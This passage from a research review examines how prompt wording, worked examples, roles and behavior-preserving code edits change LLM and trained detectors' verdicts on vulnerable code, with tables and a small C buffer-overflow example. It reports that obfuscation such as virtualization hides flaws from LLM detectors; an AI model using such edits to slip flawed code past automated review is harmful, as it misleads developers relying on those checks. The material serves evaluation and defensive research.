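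| Use after free (CWE-416) | 57 | Instructions derived from three pairs, R1 | 26.2% | 11.9 | 17.2 |

The last column shows the change in recall minus the false positive rate. It is twice the reported gain in accuracy, because this difference equals 2 × accuracy − 1 when half the samples are vulnerable. An increase is a sign that the model better distinguishes vulnerable samples from safe ones. In Shahriar and colleagues' experiments, which changed only the context, the difference hardly changed.

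The real gains are probably smaller than those in the table. Ceka and colleagues picked the best combination of prompt and model for each class after seeing the results, and for integer overflow the gain is only about three pairs. However, the prompts naming the class also did better than the basic question on average across all models and classes, so selection can't explain the whole gain.

Some of the gain may also come from asking a narrower question. A model that detects another real flaw in a patched function is marked wrong on the basic question, but it can correctly answer "no" when asked about the original class. The narrower question makes the verdicts more useful to someone who cares about one class, but the gain doesn't mean that the model analyzes the code better.

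The paper doesn't show whether the models caught more flaws or raised fewer false alarms. For each best result, it lists the same rate for missed flaws and false alarms, such as 39.6% for both on command injection. Those rates would mean an accuracy of 60.4%, but the paper reports 80.0%.

### Lists of candidate classes

Listing many vulnerability classes in the prompt spares its writer from having to guess which one to name. Dozono, Gasiba and Stocco (2026), in *Large Language Models for Secure Code Assessment*, tested such a list with six models from 2024 or earlier, on 378 snippets in five programming languages. They asked the models for the CWE class of each snippet, or "non-vul" if it was safe, with and without a list of the 25 most dangerous classes.

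The list raised GPT-4o's F1 score for naming the class from about 0.2 to 0.6, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 0.13 to 0.51 with one of the two system prompts. The scores of two small CodeLlama models barely changed. Large gains are unsurprising, since all the vulnerable snippets belonged to the 25 classes on the list, which ruled out hundreds of wrong answers. In a real audit, the flaw might not be on the list, and the study did not test that case.

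The prompt with the list also stated that the code "should have a vulnerability" from one of the classes, although half the snippets were safe. It still allowed "non-vul" as an answer, but the published scores are averaged over all the classes, so they don't show how often the models wrongly flagged safe code. Dozono and colleagues later built a programming tool that first asks whether the code is vulnerable and shows the list only if the answer is yes, which keeps the list from influencing the first verdict.

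### Wrong and absent classes

None of these experiments used a prompt that named a class unrelated to the code. Ceka and colleagues say they left out a full comparison across classes because of the cost, having already run more than 190,000 queries. There is therefore no good estimate of how often a model reports SQL injection in code that has none because the prompt mentioned it, or misses a buffer overflow because the prompt named another class.

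False alerts from static analyzers are the closest substitute, since each one names a problem that isn't there. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a Java program that stores a user's input under one key and a harmless fixed value under another, then runs a system command using the harmless value. Two analyzers reported command injection because they didn't track the keys, but anyone who reads the code can see that the alert is wrong.

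They asked models whether such alerts were real. On C and C++ code newer than the model's training data, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected only 36.4% of the false alerts when it answered from a plain prompt alone, even though the prompt asked neutrally whether each alert was real or false. It rejected 95.5% when it worked as an agent and could look through the other files.

This still doesn't isolate the effect of the hint, because Xiong and Zhang didn't ask about the same code without an alert. The model might have called much of it vulnerable anyway. Analyzers also produce false alerts mostly where the code looks dangerous, so rejecting one is harder than rejecting a class picked at random.

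Results also varied by class in *ZeroFalse* (2025), which gave models guidance for the alert's vulnerability class and a trace of how data moves through the program. The strongest models had nearly perfect F1 scores on several injection classes, while some of the others scored close to zero on weak encryption and trust boundary violations. Because the models received the guidance and the trace together, the results don't show how much the guidance alone helped.

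Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, ran something close to a test of naming classes that the code doesn't contain. In its *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), two agents searched 11 open-source Python applications for six vulnerability classes, one class at a time. In every prompt, the researchers claimed that someone had reported "several" flaws of that class and asked the agent to find them all. They then checked all 445 findings by hand.

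| Class | Claude Code, reports | Claude Code, real | Codex, reports | Codex, real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authentication bypass | 58 | 6 | 37 | 5 |
| Access to other users' data | 59 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Path traversal | 36 | 5 | 17 | 8 |
| SQL injection | 38 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Server-side request forgery | 65 | 8 | 23 | 8 |
| Cross-site scripting | 74 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Total | 330 | 46 | 115 | 21 |

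Claude Code found two real SQL injections, so it found none in at least nine of the 11 applications. It also made 36 false reports of SQL injection. Many of these probably came from applications without the flaw, where the prompt's claim was untrue. But the experiment can't show that the claim caused the false reports, because Semgrep didn't try a prompt without it. Semgrep thinks the main problem was that the agents lost track of data as it moved between functions and files.

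Specific false claims may do less harm, as with Liu and Gao's false alarms about a particular missing check. That result may not apply to a bare class name, which offers less to verify.

A proper control would ask the same model about the same code several times, naming the true class, an absent class or no class. The absent classes should include close relatives of the true one. SQL injection is too easy to rule out in `set_label`, which doesn't use a database, so reading past the end of a buffer would be a harder test. The key comparison is between how often the model reports the absent class when the prompt names it and when it doesn't, after subtracting run-to-run variation.

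To test whether naming one vulnerability class makes a model miss others, the prompt must also request any other flaws. If the question is only about SQL injection, "no" is the correct answer for a function that has a buffer overflow but no SQL injection.

### The cost of one pass per class

Separate passes give each class more attention, but every pass adds its own false reports. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, 10 of them flawed, each with a different class of flaw. A general audit finds 6 of the flaws and wrongly flags 5% of the safe functions, which makes about 50 false reports. Ten separate passes do better individually. Together they find 8 flaws, and each pass wrongly flags only 2% of the functions without its class:

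10 × 999 × 0.02 ≈ 200 false reports.

The share of reports that are true falls from about 11% to 4%, even though each pass is more accurate than the general audit. Together, the passes find two more flaws than the general audit but produce 150 more false reports. To produce no more false reports than the general audit, each pass would need a false positive rate of about 0.5%.

The number of safe functions wrongly flagged depends on whether the passes make the same mistakes. If their errors are independent, ten passes with a 2% false-positive rate will flag about 18% of safe functions at least once. If the same suspicious functions trigger every pass, the share could be as low as 2%, but someone would still have to read all 200 reports. Some passes will also take far more work to review than others, since default flagging rates vary so much by class.

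A complete audit would need many more passes. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of security tasks for agents, counts 694 weaknesses in the CWE list. With 694 passes, each would need a false positive rate of roughly 0.007% to match the general audit in the example.

In Semgrep's experiment, Claude Code made 66 passes, which cost $114 in total and produced 284 false reports, or about four per pass. Li and colleagues needed 25 minutes to check each warning. At that rate, checking all 330 reports would take about 137 hours, so human time is the main expense. A general review produced far fewer reports but also found fewer flaws. Claude Code's built-in security review found one flaw in three of the applications, though its developers designed it to check recent changes rather than whole programs.

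Zhang and colleagues suggest using extra computing to find more flaws by trying each CWE class, of which there are fewer than 1,000. This is more plausible if an automatic check requires the agent to demonstrate a working attack, since most false reports would then fail before reaching a person. However, they didn't compare this approach with hundreds of further attempts without a hint, which would also find more flaws, so their experiment doesn't show that naming the classes is worth the extra computing.

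Newer models seem to produce fewer false reports when the prompt specifies what to look for. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) used prompts that described the target flaws, their common patterns and what to skip. About 70% of the reports from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were real, compared with 14% and 18% for the two agents in the earlier experiment. The prompts and test code also changed, so the newer models may not account for all of the improvement.

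With those prompts, Opus still found only 13% of the known flaws, and GPT-5.5 found 9%. Semgrep attributes this to poor coverage, because a model searching a repository on its own can overlook up to 90% of the places where outside requests enter a program. Semgrep sells a product that lists those places for the model, so it has an interest in this explanation. The explanation does fit the low recall, though, and naming a vulnerability class wouldn't by itself fix poor coverage, because the name doesn't show where in the code to look.

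## Comparisons of role, few-shot and step-by-step prompts

Much of the common advice on prompting is to tell the model to act as an expert, show it a few solved cases or ask it to think before it answers. This advice is the same whatever code is under review. A prompt with none of these additions is called zero-shot.

| Strategy | What it could look like for `set_label` |
| --- | --- |
| Role | "You are a security expert. Is this function vulnerable?" |
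| Worked examples (few-shot) | Two other functions, labeled "vulnerable" and "safe", followed by `set_label` |
| Step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought) | "Work out how large `len` can be, then decide." |
| Reasoning only when needed (adaptive) | "If the answer is obvious, give it. Otherwise reason through the risks." |
| Majority vote (self-consistency) | Ask five times and take the most common answer |

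*PromptAudit* (Camarato, Hmaiti et al., 2026) compared a zero-shot prompt with the last four of these strategies. It used 6,074 code samples in 16 languages, half from before a fix and half from after it, drawn from 1,000 CVEs in CVEfixes. It tested five open models from 2023 and 2024, each with about 7 billion parameters: CodeLlama, Mistral, Falcon, DeepSeek-Coder and Gemma. Every model ran at temperature 0.2 with a limit of 250 tokens per answer, and the same software extracted all the verdicts, so only the prompt template changed.

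The table gives recall, then false positive rate, in percent, for the four templates that ask for a single answer. The false positive rates are calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Step by step | Only when needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama | 86 / 89 | 70 / 73 | 68 / 66 | 28 / 29 |
| Mistral | 44 / 44 | 36 / 34 | 42 / 39 | 28 / 26 |
| Falcon | 48 / 47 | 54 / 53 | 54 / 52 | 22 / 23 |
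| DeepSeek-Coder | 22 / 23 | 50 / 46 | 23 / 24 | 23 / 24 |
| Gemma | 6 / 5 | 6 / 3 | 42 / 44 | 6 / 6 |

CodeLlama's recall fell from 0.865 with the zero-shot prompt to 0.279 with the adaptive one, while its precision was 0.492 with both. Recall and the false positive rate were within 4 points of each other in every condition. Camarato and colleagues conclude that the choice of template acts as a hidden decision threshold, as Shahriar and colleagues found for context. Even if wrong labels in CVEfixes hide half of the true difference between the two rates, that difference would still be small compared with the changes in recall between prompts.

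Gemma's few-shot result is the best candidate for a real improvement, because Gemma flagged 105 patched samples instead of 153 while its recall hardly changed. But it still missed 94% of the vulnerable samples, so the improvement has little practical value.

The effects of individual templates are much less certain than the overall pattern. Camarato and colleagues ran each combination once, then tested a representative subset of 1,232 samples to study the output format. CodeLlama's F1 with the adaptive prompt rose from 0.356 in the main run to 0.633 in the subset. At a precision near one half, an F1 of 0.633 means a recall of about 0.86, so the study's most striking drop doesn't appear in the subset. DeepSeek-Coder's zero-shot F1 fell from 0.308 to 0.083. Camarato and colleagues don't explain these differences, which seem too large to come from the choice of samples.

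### Missing verdicts

If the software can't extract a verdict from an answer, the study counts it as an abstention. To penalize abstentions, Camarato and colleagues use a score they call effective F1:

effective F1 = F1 × (1 − abstention rate)

With the step-by-step prompt, Falcon had an F1 of 0.524 and abstained on 27.5% of samples, for an effective F1 of 0.380. With majority voting, it had an F1 of 0.304 and abstained on 76% of samples, for an effective F1 of 0.073.

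This score penalizes some abstentions twice, because the study's recall already counts an abstention on vulnerable code as a miss. It also rewards indiscriminate flagging, just as F1 does. A program that answered "VULNERABLE" every time would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and no abstentions, so its effective F1 would be 0.667. None of the 25 combinations of model and template scored that high. CodeLlama with the zero-shot prompt came closest, at 0.593, and it flagged 89% of the patched samples.

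Majority voting had an average abstention rate of 55%, which Camarato and colleagues attribute to models giving conflicting answers. Disagreement alone can't explain this, because with five votes and two possible verdicts, one verdict gets at least three votes unless some answers are unreadable. Gemma abstained on 39% of samples under voting, even though its single answers to the same adaptive template were all readable.

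Gemma's 49% recall under voting is just as puzzling, because single answers to the same template caught only 6% of the vulnerable samples. In the smaller test, four of the five models abstained on 0% to 6% of samples under voting, and Falcon abstained on 33%. The 55% figure therefore probably reflects a fault or a changed setting in the main run, so it isn't good evidence that voting makes models abstain.

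Moving the verdict from the first line of the output, the default, to the last line also raised average abstention from 9.2% to 32.6%, and Mistral's rate with the step-by-step prompt from 0.2% to 50%. The 250-token limit may explain much of this increase, since a model that writes its explanation first can run out of space before it reaches the verdict. Mistral's 50% abstention rate therefore may not mean that it was unsure about half the code.

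The extraction software can also create abstentions. If it finds no clear verdict line, it searches the whole answer for words such as "safe" and "exploitable" and records no verdict if the evidence is mixed. An answer that called a function safe but mentioned a way to make it exploitable could therefore count as an abstention. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) makes such effects easier to see by scoring models twice, once on readable answers only and once with unreadable answers counted as failures.

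### Step-by-step reasoning

In *PromptAudit*, the step-by-step template had the highest average effective F1, at 0.427 compared with 0.361 for zero-shot. But in the main run the reasoning came after the verdict, so the reasoning can't have affected it.

Besides asking for reasoning, the template listed things to consider, such as input validation, memory safety and race conditions. That list may have made Gemma more likely to label any code vulnerable, since its recall and false positive rate both rose by more than 35 points.

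The smaller test included prompts that put the reasoning before the verdict. Their average F1 was 0.46 with the step-by-step template and 0.42 with zero-shot. The paper gives no false positive rates for this comparison, so the difference could come simply from the models flagging more code as vulnerable.

*An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* tested prompts by having seven models write full reviews of 534 files from four OpenStack and Qt projects, although many files were too long for some of the models. A human reviewer had already pointed out a security defect in each file. Two of the researchers read the models' reviews and judged whether they identified that defect. The researchers ran each combination of model and prompt three times.

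The basic prompt asked for any security defects, with line numbers and fixes. Of the other four, one added a reviewer role and the project's name, another added an instruction to use the CWE as a reference, and a third added a list of ten broad CWE classes. The fourth added a two-step procedure in which the model used the commit message (the programmer's description of the change) to write the surrounding code it couldn't see, then reviewed the file in that context. The researchers later gave DeepSeek-R1 a sixth prompt with the commit message and an instruction to think step by step, but didn't have it write the missing code.

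| Prompt | GPT-4, known defect found | GPT-4, no useful finding | DeepSeek-R1, known defect found | DeepSeek-R1, no useful finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 8.5% | 57.9% | 11.9% | 32.8% |
| Reviewer role and project name | 8.6% | 62.9% | 9.1% | 26.1% |
| CWE as a reference | 8.9% | 45.3% | 8.9% | 25.4% |
| Ten broad classes | 12.9% | 41.1% | 10.9% | 26.6% |
| Invented context, then review | 10.3% | 51.1% | 9.7% | 40.2% |
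| Commit message, step by step | – | – | 12.3% | 31.3% |

"Found" includes answers that were only partly right about the defect's type or location. In the remaining cases, the model reported some other defect, which the researchers could not confirm or rule out.

The step-by-step prompt raised DeepSeek-R1's rate by 0.4 points, or about two files out of 503, and the commit message may have caused this increase. On the 57 files short enough to use with every model and prompt, the same prompt lowered the rate from 24.0% to 18.1%. The two-step procedure sometimes hurt results because the invented code made a real defect look harmless.

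All the files contained a known defect, so the study has no false positive rate. GPT-4's gain from the list of classes is the largest in the table, and it could reflect more accurate reports, more reports or both. GPT-4's share of answers with no useful finding fell by 17 points, but its share of known defects found rose by only 4 points, so most of the additional reports were about other possible defects.

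*QuiLL* (2025) reports more favorable results for structured reasoning. Of the four prompts tested, the one that told models to plan their analysis before carrying it out performed best overall, particularly with GPT-4 and Llama 3. A prompt that split the task into understanding the code, locating possible flaws and justifying the verdict gave the most consistent results across models. Both prompts spell out a procedure, which may help more than a general instruction to think step by step.

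### A role for the reviewer

The security code review study is also the closest test of a reviewer role, which is different from a claim about who wrote the code. GPT-4's detection rate was 8.5% without the role and 8.6% with it. DeepSeek-R1 returned at least one useful finding more often with the role, but it found fewer of the known defects. The effects on the other five models were small and went in both directions. However, the prompt described an ordinary code reviewer rather than a security expert, and the project's name may have had its own effect.

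Experiments outside security have also found that expert roles do little for accuracy. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that such roles usually helped or made no significant difference, but irrelevant details in the expert's description could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), expert roles reduced accuracy in all four subject areas of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Shorter descriptions reduced it less.

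Giving a model a role can change how its answers read. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared prompts on 1,140 questions using 38 expert roles. Overall quality changed little, but answers written in a role seemed more expert and better structured, and were harder to read. If the same happens in code review, a report written in the role of a security expert could be more persuasive without being more accurate.

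In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026), a longer prompt that included an expert role did much better than a minimal one. Four models searched a production TypeScript codebase whose flaws were not yet public. The minimal prompt only asked for vulnerabilities. The engineered prompt added the role, a table of vulnerability categories and guidance on avoiding false positives. The figures are averages of two runs, after each model had rechecked its own findings.

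| Model | Confirmed flaws, minimal | Confirmed flaws, engineered | False or unresolved reports, minimal | False or unresolved reports, engineered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 10.0% | 6.5% |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 13.3% | 28.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 32.3% | 20.8% |

Three of the models found more real flaws and made fewer false reports. This looks like a real improvement, because a model that was only more willing to flag code would normally make more false reports too. GLM-5.1 found more than twice as many confirmed flaws, but its false or unresolved reports also rose, from about 5 to 28. Its cost per run rose from $13 to $71, which suggests that it did far more work.

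The role is probably not the main reason for these gains, since roles have little effect elsewhere. The category table and the guidance on false positives are at least as plausible as explanations, but Galea Curmi and Wilde did not test the parts separately. There were also only two runs, and a model's yield under the minimal prompt could change by a third from one to the next.

### Worked examples

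Few-shot examples can show a model what a missing check looks like, but they can also suggest how often the answer should be "vulnerable". Studies that compare only overall scores have mixed results on whether examples help. In *LLMs in Code Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), few-shot prompts did about as well as zero-shot prompts, and in *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025), which covered 22 models, zero-shot prompts did better. But in *Retrieval-Augmented Few-Shot Prompting Versus Fine-Tuning for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025), adding ten examples similar to the code under review raised F1 from 36% to 71%.

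The choice of examples explains some of this. Hannan, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Selecting Few-Shot Examples for Effective LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, gave models sets of 20 labeled programs. Some sets were random, some contained programs the model had previously misjudged, and some contained the programs most similar to the one under review. *Llama-based source code vulnerability detection* (2025) made a similar comparison on BigVul, another dataset built from fixing commits. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from each study's published scores.

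| Model and test code | Examples | Recall | False positive rate | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, PrimeVul | None | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| | Random | 23% | 23% | 1 |
| | Earlier mistakes | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini, PrimeVul | None | 75% | 68% | 7 |
| | Most similar | 62% | 51% | 11 |
| GPT-5-mini, Python code from SVEN | None | 84% | 32% | 53 |
| | Most similar | 84% | 5% | 79 |
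| Llama 3.1 8B, BigVul | None | 64% | 84% | −20 |
| | Random | 28% | 10% | 18 |
| | Most similar | 67% | 27% | 40 |

On PrimeVul, Qwen went from flagging almost nothing to flagging everything, and its accuracy was 50% both times. The mix of labels in the prompt's examples is a likely cause. A model that calls all code safe makes mistakes only on vulnerable code, so the first examples it collects from its mistakes are all labeled "vulnerable", and a prompt full of them could lead the model to treat that as the usual answer. This is a guess, because Hannan and colleagues don't report the final mix.

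The same method made Gemma 3 4B swing between extremes. Its average recall on PrimeVul was 44% and its average F1 only 0.34. Five similar runs could not produce both figures, but two runs that flagged everything and three that flagged almost nothing would fit them well. These averages suggest that drawing different examples can reverse the model's usual answer, although the paper describes the variation between runs as minimal.

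None of these experiments shuffled a fixed set of examples, so they don't show whether the order matters. The published few-shot template in *PromptAudit* always shows a vulnerable function first and its patched version second. A test of order would use the same examples in both orders, then repeat the comparison with mostly vulnerable and mostly safe sets of examples.

Similar examples sometimes helped the models tell vulnerable code from safe code. On the Python code, GPT-5-mini's false alarms fell from 12 of 38 safe functions to 2, while its recall stayed the same. Qwen's accuracy on this code rose from 71% to 79%. The GPT-5-mini result comes from a single run on 76 functions covering only four CWE classes. On PrimeVul, which covers many more classes, the same method mostly made GPT-5-mini flag less code.

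On BigVul, few-shot examples similar to the code under review cut Llama's false positive rate from 84% to 27% and left its recall almost unchanged. Random examples also helped the model distinguish vulnerable from non-vulnerable code, but they made it miss most of the vulnerabilities. Examples from the same CWE class did no better than random ones, so the benefit seems to come from close similarity to the code under review.

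That similarity may make the test too easy. If the pool of examples contains a near copy of the function under review, the model can repeat the copy's label without analyzing the code. *From Lab to Reality* guards against this by removing test functions that match or are closely related to an example. It also chooses examples in complete pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, which keeps the labels balanced.

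The best evidence for improving how well models distinguish vulnerable code from safe code comes from prompts that include relevant information, such as similar labeled code or guidance on common false alarms. Random examples also helped on BigVul, but on PrimeVul they mostly changed how much code the models flagged. Roles and general instructions to reason have not shown a comparable benefit.

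## Tests with code edits that leave behavior unchanged

Researchers can also keep the prompt fixed and edit the code without changing its behavior. They start with code they know to be vulnerable or safe and record the model's verdict. They then make the edit, confirm that the code's behavior and any flaw are unchanged, and ask the model again.

This version of `set_label` copies the text one character at a time, still without checking `len`:

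```c
void set_label(struct item *it, const char *src, size_t len) {
    size_t i;
    for (i = 0; i < len; i++)
        it->label[i] = src[i];
    it->label[len] = '\0';
}
```

The next version replaces the names with single letters, swaps the order of two parameters, adds a block under `if (0)` that never runs, and changes the `for` loop to a `while` loop.

```c
void f(struct item *a, size_t c, const char *b) {
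    size_t d = 0;
    if (0) { d = 7; }
    while (d < c) {
        a->label[d] = b[d];
        d++;
    }
    a->label[c] = '\0';
}
```

Passing 500 bytes to the function overwrites memory in both the original code and the edited version, which renames the function and reorders its parameters. The two versions are equivalent only if every call to the function is updated to match. Researchers usually test one edit at a time to see which ones change the model's judgment.

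Confirming that an edit leaves a program's behavior unchanged takes work. When Lu and colleagues tested whether correct explanations survive such edits, they used Juliet, a collection of small artificial test programs. Real vulnerabilities often depend on other functions and on how the project is built, which makes it hard to edit the code without affecting the flaw. The researchers applied 26 kinds of edit, then compiled the edited programs and checked them by hand. Two of them also marked the lines that cause each flaw, and the edits did not change those lines.

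The last step is to count the verdicts that change in each direction. Suppose a model judges 200 functions before and after an edit, and 14 verdicts change from right to wrong while 10 change from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only 2 percentage points, although 12% of the verdicts changed. Researchers still have to subtract run-to-run variation from that 12%.

### Detectors trained on labeled code

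Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, applied 11 edits to the test data of six detectors. The detectors are small language models, such as CodeBERT and UniXcoder, that researchers train further on functions labeled vulnerable or safe, and they don't answer a written request. On CodeXGLUE, a dataset of C functions from two open-source projects, the edits lowered the detectors' average accuracy by 2.5 points from 65.7%. On a second dataset, VulDeePecker, the edits lowered the average F1 by 4.3 points.

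Some edits did far more damage than others on CodeXGLUE.

| Edit | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Adding whitespace | Less than 1 on average |
| Renaming the function or its parameters | About 1 or less |
| Removing comments | About 1 or less |
| Reordering the parameters | 2.3 to 10.6, depending on the detector |
| Adding code from the training set as a comment | 2.1 to 11.5 |
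| Adding a call to a new function that returns nothing | 1.8 to 18.1 |

Risse and Böhme take a 1-point drop to mean that 1% of the verdicts changed from right to wrong. The drop is the net change, so the number of verdicts that flipped could be much larger.

Training detectors on edited code can help them cope with a particular edit without making them less dependent on surface features in general. When Risse and Böhme applied the same edit to the training and test data, the detectors recovered 69.0% of the lost accuracy on CodeXGLUE and 66.2% of the lost F1 on VulDeePecker. But when they trained on one edit and tested on another, the loss was larger than with ordinary training data, by 30.2% on CodeXGLUE and 77.5% on VulDeePecker. Training on a random mix of edits other than the one tested recovered part of the loss, perhaps because some of the edits resemble each other.

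*Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested trained detectors on four edits to control flow, the order in which a program runs its statements.

| Edit | Example | Average fall in performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Splitting a condition | `if (a && b)` becomes two nested `if` statements | 1.3% |
| Reversing a comparison | `a < b` becomes `b > a` | Between the other two |
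| Converting a loop | `for` becomes `while`, or the reverse | Between the other two |
| Negating a branch | `if (a) X else Y` becomes `if (!a) Y else X` | 15.8% |

They suggest that negating a branch lowers performance the most because it separates pieces of code that belong together. That is plausible, but the way they built the test set may explain part of the drop. They made a separate copy of a function for each place an edit could be applied, which turned 23,144 functions into 48,182. A function with many branches therefore appears several times in the edited set but only once in the original. If such functions are harder to judge, performance would fall even if the edit had no effect.

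UniXcoder lost only 0.1% on average in this experiment. In Risse and Böhme's experiment on CodeXGLUE, it lost 4.3 points on average, the most of the six detectors, and even adding a simple comment hurt its performance. The two experiments differed in training data as well as edits, but the contrast is a reason not to call a detector robust after testing it on only one family of edits.

Li, Qi and colleagues also replaced every variable name, parameter name and string with a neutral label such as `VAR0`. The detectors' false positive rate fell and they missed more flaws, but the average of their accuracy on vulnerable and safe code fell by only 1%, so the change mostly made them less likely to flag code. The performance of PDBERT, a detector trained on code with line breaks, fell by about 6.9% when the researchers removed the line breaks from the test code.

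*LLMxCPG* (Lekssays et al., 2025) presents a detector that first reduces the code to the lines relevant to a suspected flaw. A trained model then computes the probability that this shorter code is vulnerable, and the detector flags the code if the probability is above a fixed threshold. The table shows how three edits changed the results. The false positive rates are approximate and calculated from the published scores.

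| Edit | PrimeVul, recall | PrimeVul, false positive rate | SVEN, recall | SVEN, false positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45% | 0% | 95% | 78% |
| Renaming the parameters | 48% | 0% | 70% | 59% |
| Adding dead code | 33% | 0% | 63% | 38% |
| Moving the code into a separate function | 68% | 33% | 87% | 63% |

When Lekssays and colleagues moved the code into a separate function, recall on PrimeVul rose from 45% to 67.5%, and precision fell from 100% to 67.5%. The model flagged 40 of the 80 samples instead of 18, so it had become more likely to flag code, although they say it became "more conservative". Recall rose while precision fell only with this edit on PrimeVul. On SVEN, all three edits made the detector flag less code. Since the threshold was fixed, the edits must have changed the probabilities.

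Removing comments had no effect, because the first stage discards them anyway.

### Models that answer a prompt

Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, applied the same idea to chat models with a framework called SecLLMHolmes. They wrote 12 short programs, half vulnerable and half patched, and applied seven trivial edits to each, producing 84 edited programs. The edits were new parameter names, a new function name, dead code, random code in a comment, extra spaces, extra line breaks and a useless function.

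They tested each model with a direct question about a named class of flaw, the prompt without worked examples that had worked best for it, and the prompt with worked examples that had worked best for it. The table shows how many of the 84 edited programs each model got wrong after judging the original correctly.

| Model | Direct question | Best prompt without examples | Best prompt with examples |
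| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM 2, chat version | 0 | 6 | 13 |
| PaLM 2, code version | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

All 12 of GPT-4's errors (14%) came with a prompt that told it to work through the code in steps as a security expert. With this prompt, GPT-4 judged 41 of the study's 48 original programs correctly, compared with 27 with the direct question, so it had more correct verdicts that could become wrong. The count also leaves out changes from wrong to right. The errors therefore don't necessarily mean that reasoning made GPT-4 less stable.

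Some of the zeros are weak evidence of robustness, because a model that gives every program the same verdict can't change its verdict when the code is edited. When Ullah and colleagues asked CodeLlama the direct question ten times about each of four programs, it called all four vulnerable every time, although two were patched versions.

Run-to-run variation may also explain some of the errors. With a different security-expert prompt at temperature 0, GPT-4 judged one vulnerable program correctly in only 4 of 10 identical runs. Ullah and colleagues didn't repeat the step-by-step prompts in this way, so it's unknown how many of GPT-4's 12 errors the edits caused.

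The paper's headline error rates, 26% and 17%, are higher partly because they include harder edits, such as names that carry a false meaning.

Later studies mostly agree that these edits affect detectors' verdicts. Kaniewski and colleagues cite six papers in which detectors did worse after changes such as renaming, reordering or reformatting. *SoK: Understanding (New) Security Issues Across AI4Code Use Cases* (2025) reports that renaming attacks worked against all six large models tested and a trained UniXcoder. Accuracy on the original code correlated little with resistance to the attacks, so a good benchmark score is not evidence of stable verdicts.

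*A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of edits. Obfuscation means making a program hard to read without changing what it does. The study applied 12 edits or groups of edits to 565 vulnerable files and tested 15 models, counting a flaw as found only if the model named its type. DeepSeek-R1's results on two of the four datasets show how much the kind of edit matters.

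| Edit | Flaws found in Solidity contracts | Flaws found in C files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78% | 29% |
| Neutral renaming | 75% | 24% |
| Deleting comments | 79% | 35% |
| Rewriting loops and branches | 77% | 20% |
| Moving some code into another language | 80% | 16% |
| Virtualization | 74% | 5% |

Virtualization replaces the program with instructions for a small custom interpreter. Li, Li and colleagues report that, across all the models, it had a success rate of about 80% in hiding flaws in C and C++ code, followed by mixing programming languages at about 75%. Few programmers would write ordinary code this way, and a human reviewer would probably notice it. The results for renaming and rewritten loops are more relevant to everyday code review.

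After the edits, models missed a flaw they had found before in 7.5% to 10.7% of cases, depending on the dataset, and found one they had missed before in 6.4% to 8.1%. For C files, these rates were 8.4% and 7.1%, so the detection rate fell by only 1.3 points. Run-to-run variation would also produce similar rates in both directions, even at the study's near-zero temperature.

Results look better when any report of a vulnerability counts as a success. By that measure, neutral renaming raised the detection rate of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the C files from 39% to 80%. All the files contained a known flaw, so the test didn't measure whether the model would also flag more safe code after renaming. A large rise in detection without a similar rise in correctly named flaws would suggest that the model had mainly become more willing to flag code.

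### What a changed verdict shows

If two programs have the same flaw or are both safe, opposite verdicts on them can't both be right. If the flip is more than run-to-run variation, it also shows that the verdict depended on something irrelevant to security, such as a name or the position of a statement. But it doesn't show that the model reached its first verdict through reasoning that the edit then disrupted.

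In an example from Ullah and colleagues, a function allows four bytes of output for each input character but replaces every ampersand with five bytes, so a string of ampersands overflows the buffer. The chat version of PaLM 2 correctly classified the original code as vulnerable, but wrongly attributed the problem to inputs longer than 32 characters, which the function already rejects. After the researchers added some spaces to the code, the model classified it as safe, with the explanation that the buffer was large enough.

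Stable verdicts don't prove that a detector understands code either. Risse and Böhme's six detectors lost only 2.5 points of accuracy to the edits on CodeXGLUE, but they averaged 43.4%, worse than guessing, on a set of vulnerable functions and their patches. They couldn't recognize when a function's security had changed.

Names can also give a reviewer legitimate information. In `set_label`, the name `len` suggests a length that someone should check, which the name `c` would not. If the model's judgment flips after neutral renaming, it may have lost a useful clue, and that loss could slow down a human reviewer too. A flip caused by extra spaces is harder to defend.

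Applying the same edit to the vulnerable and patched versions of a piece of code would help show whether the edit changed how readily the model flags code or how well it distinguishes vulnerable code from patched code.

### Other reasons a verdict might change

A model may react to how unusual an edit makes the code look rather than to the missing name or moved statement. Risse and Böhme checked for this by measuring how predictable the code was to a language model before and after their edits, and found that the edits didn't make it less predictable. Virtualized code would very likely fail this check.

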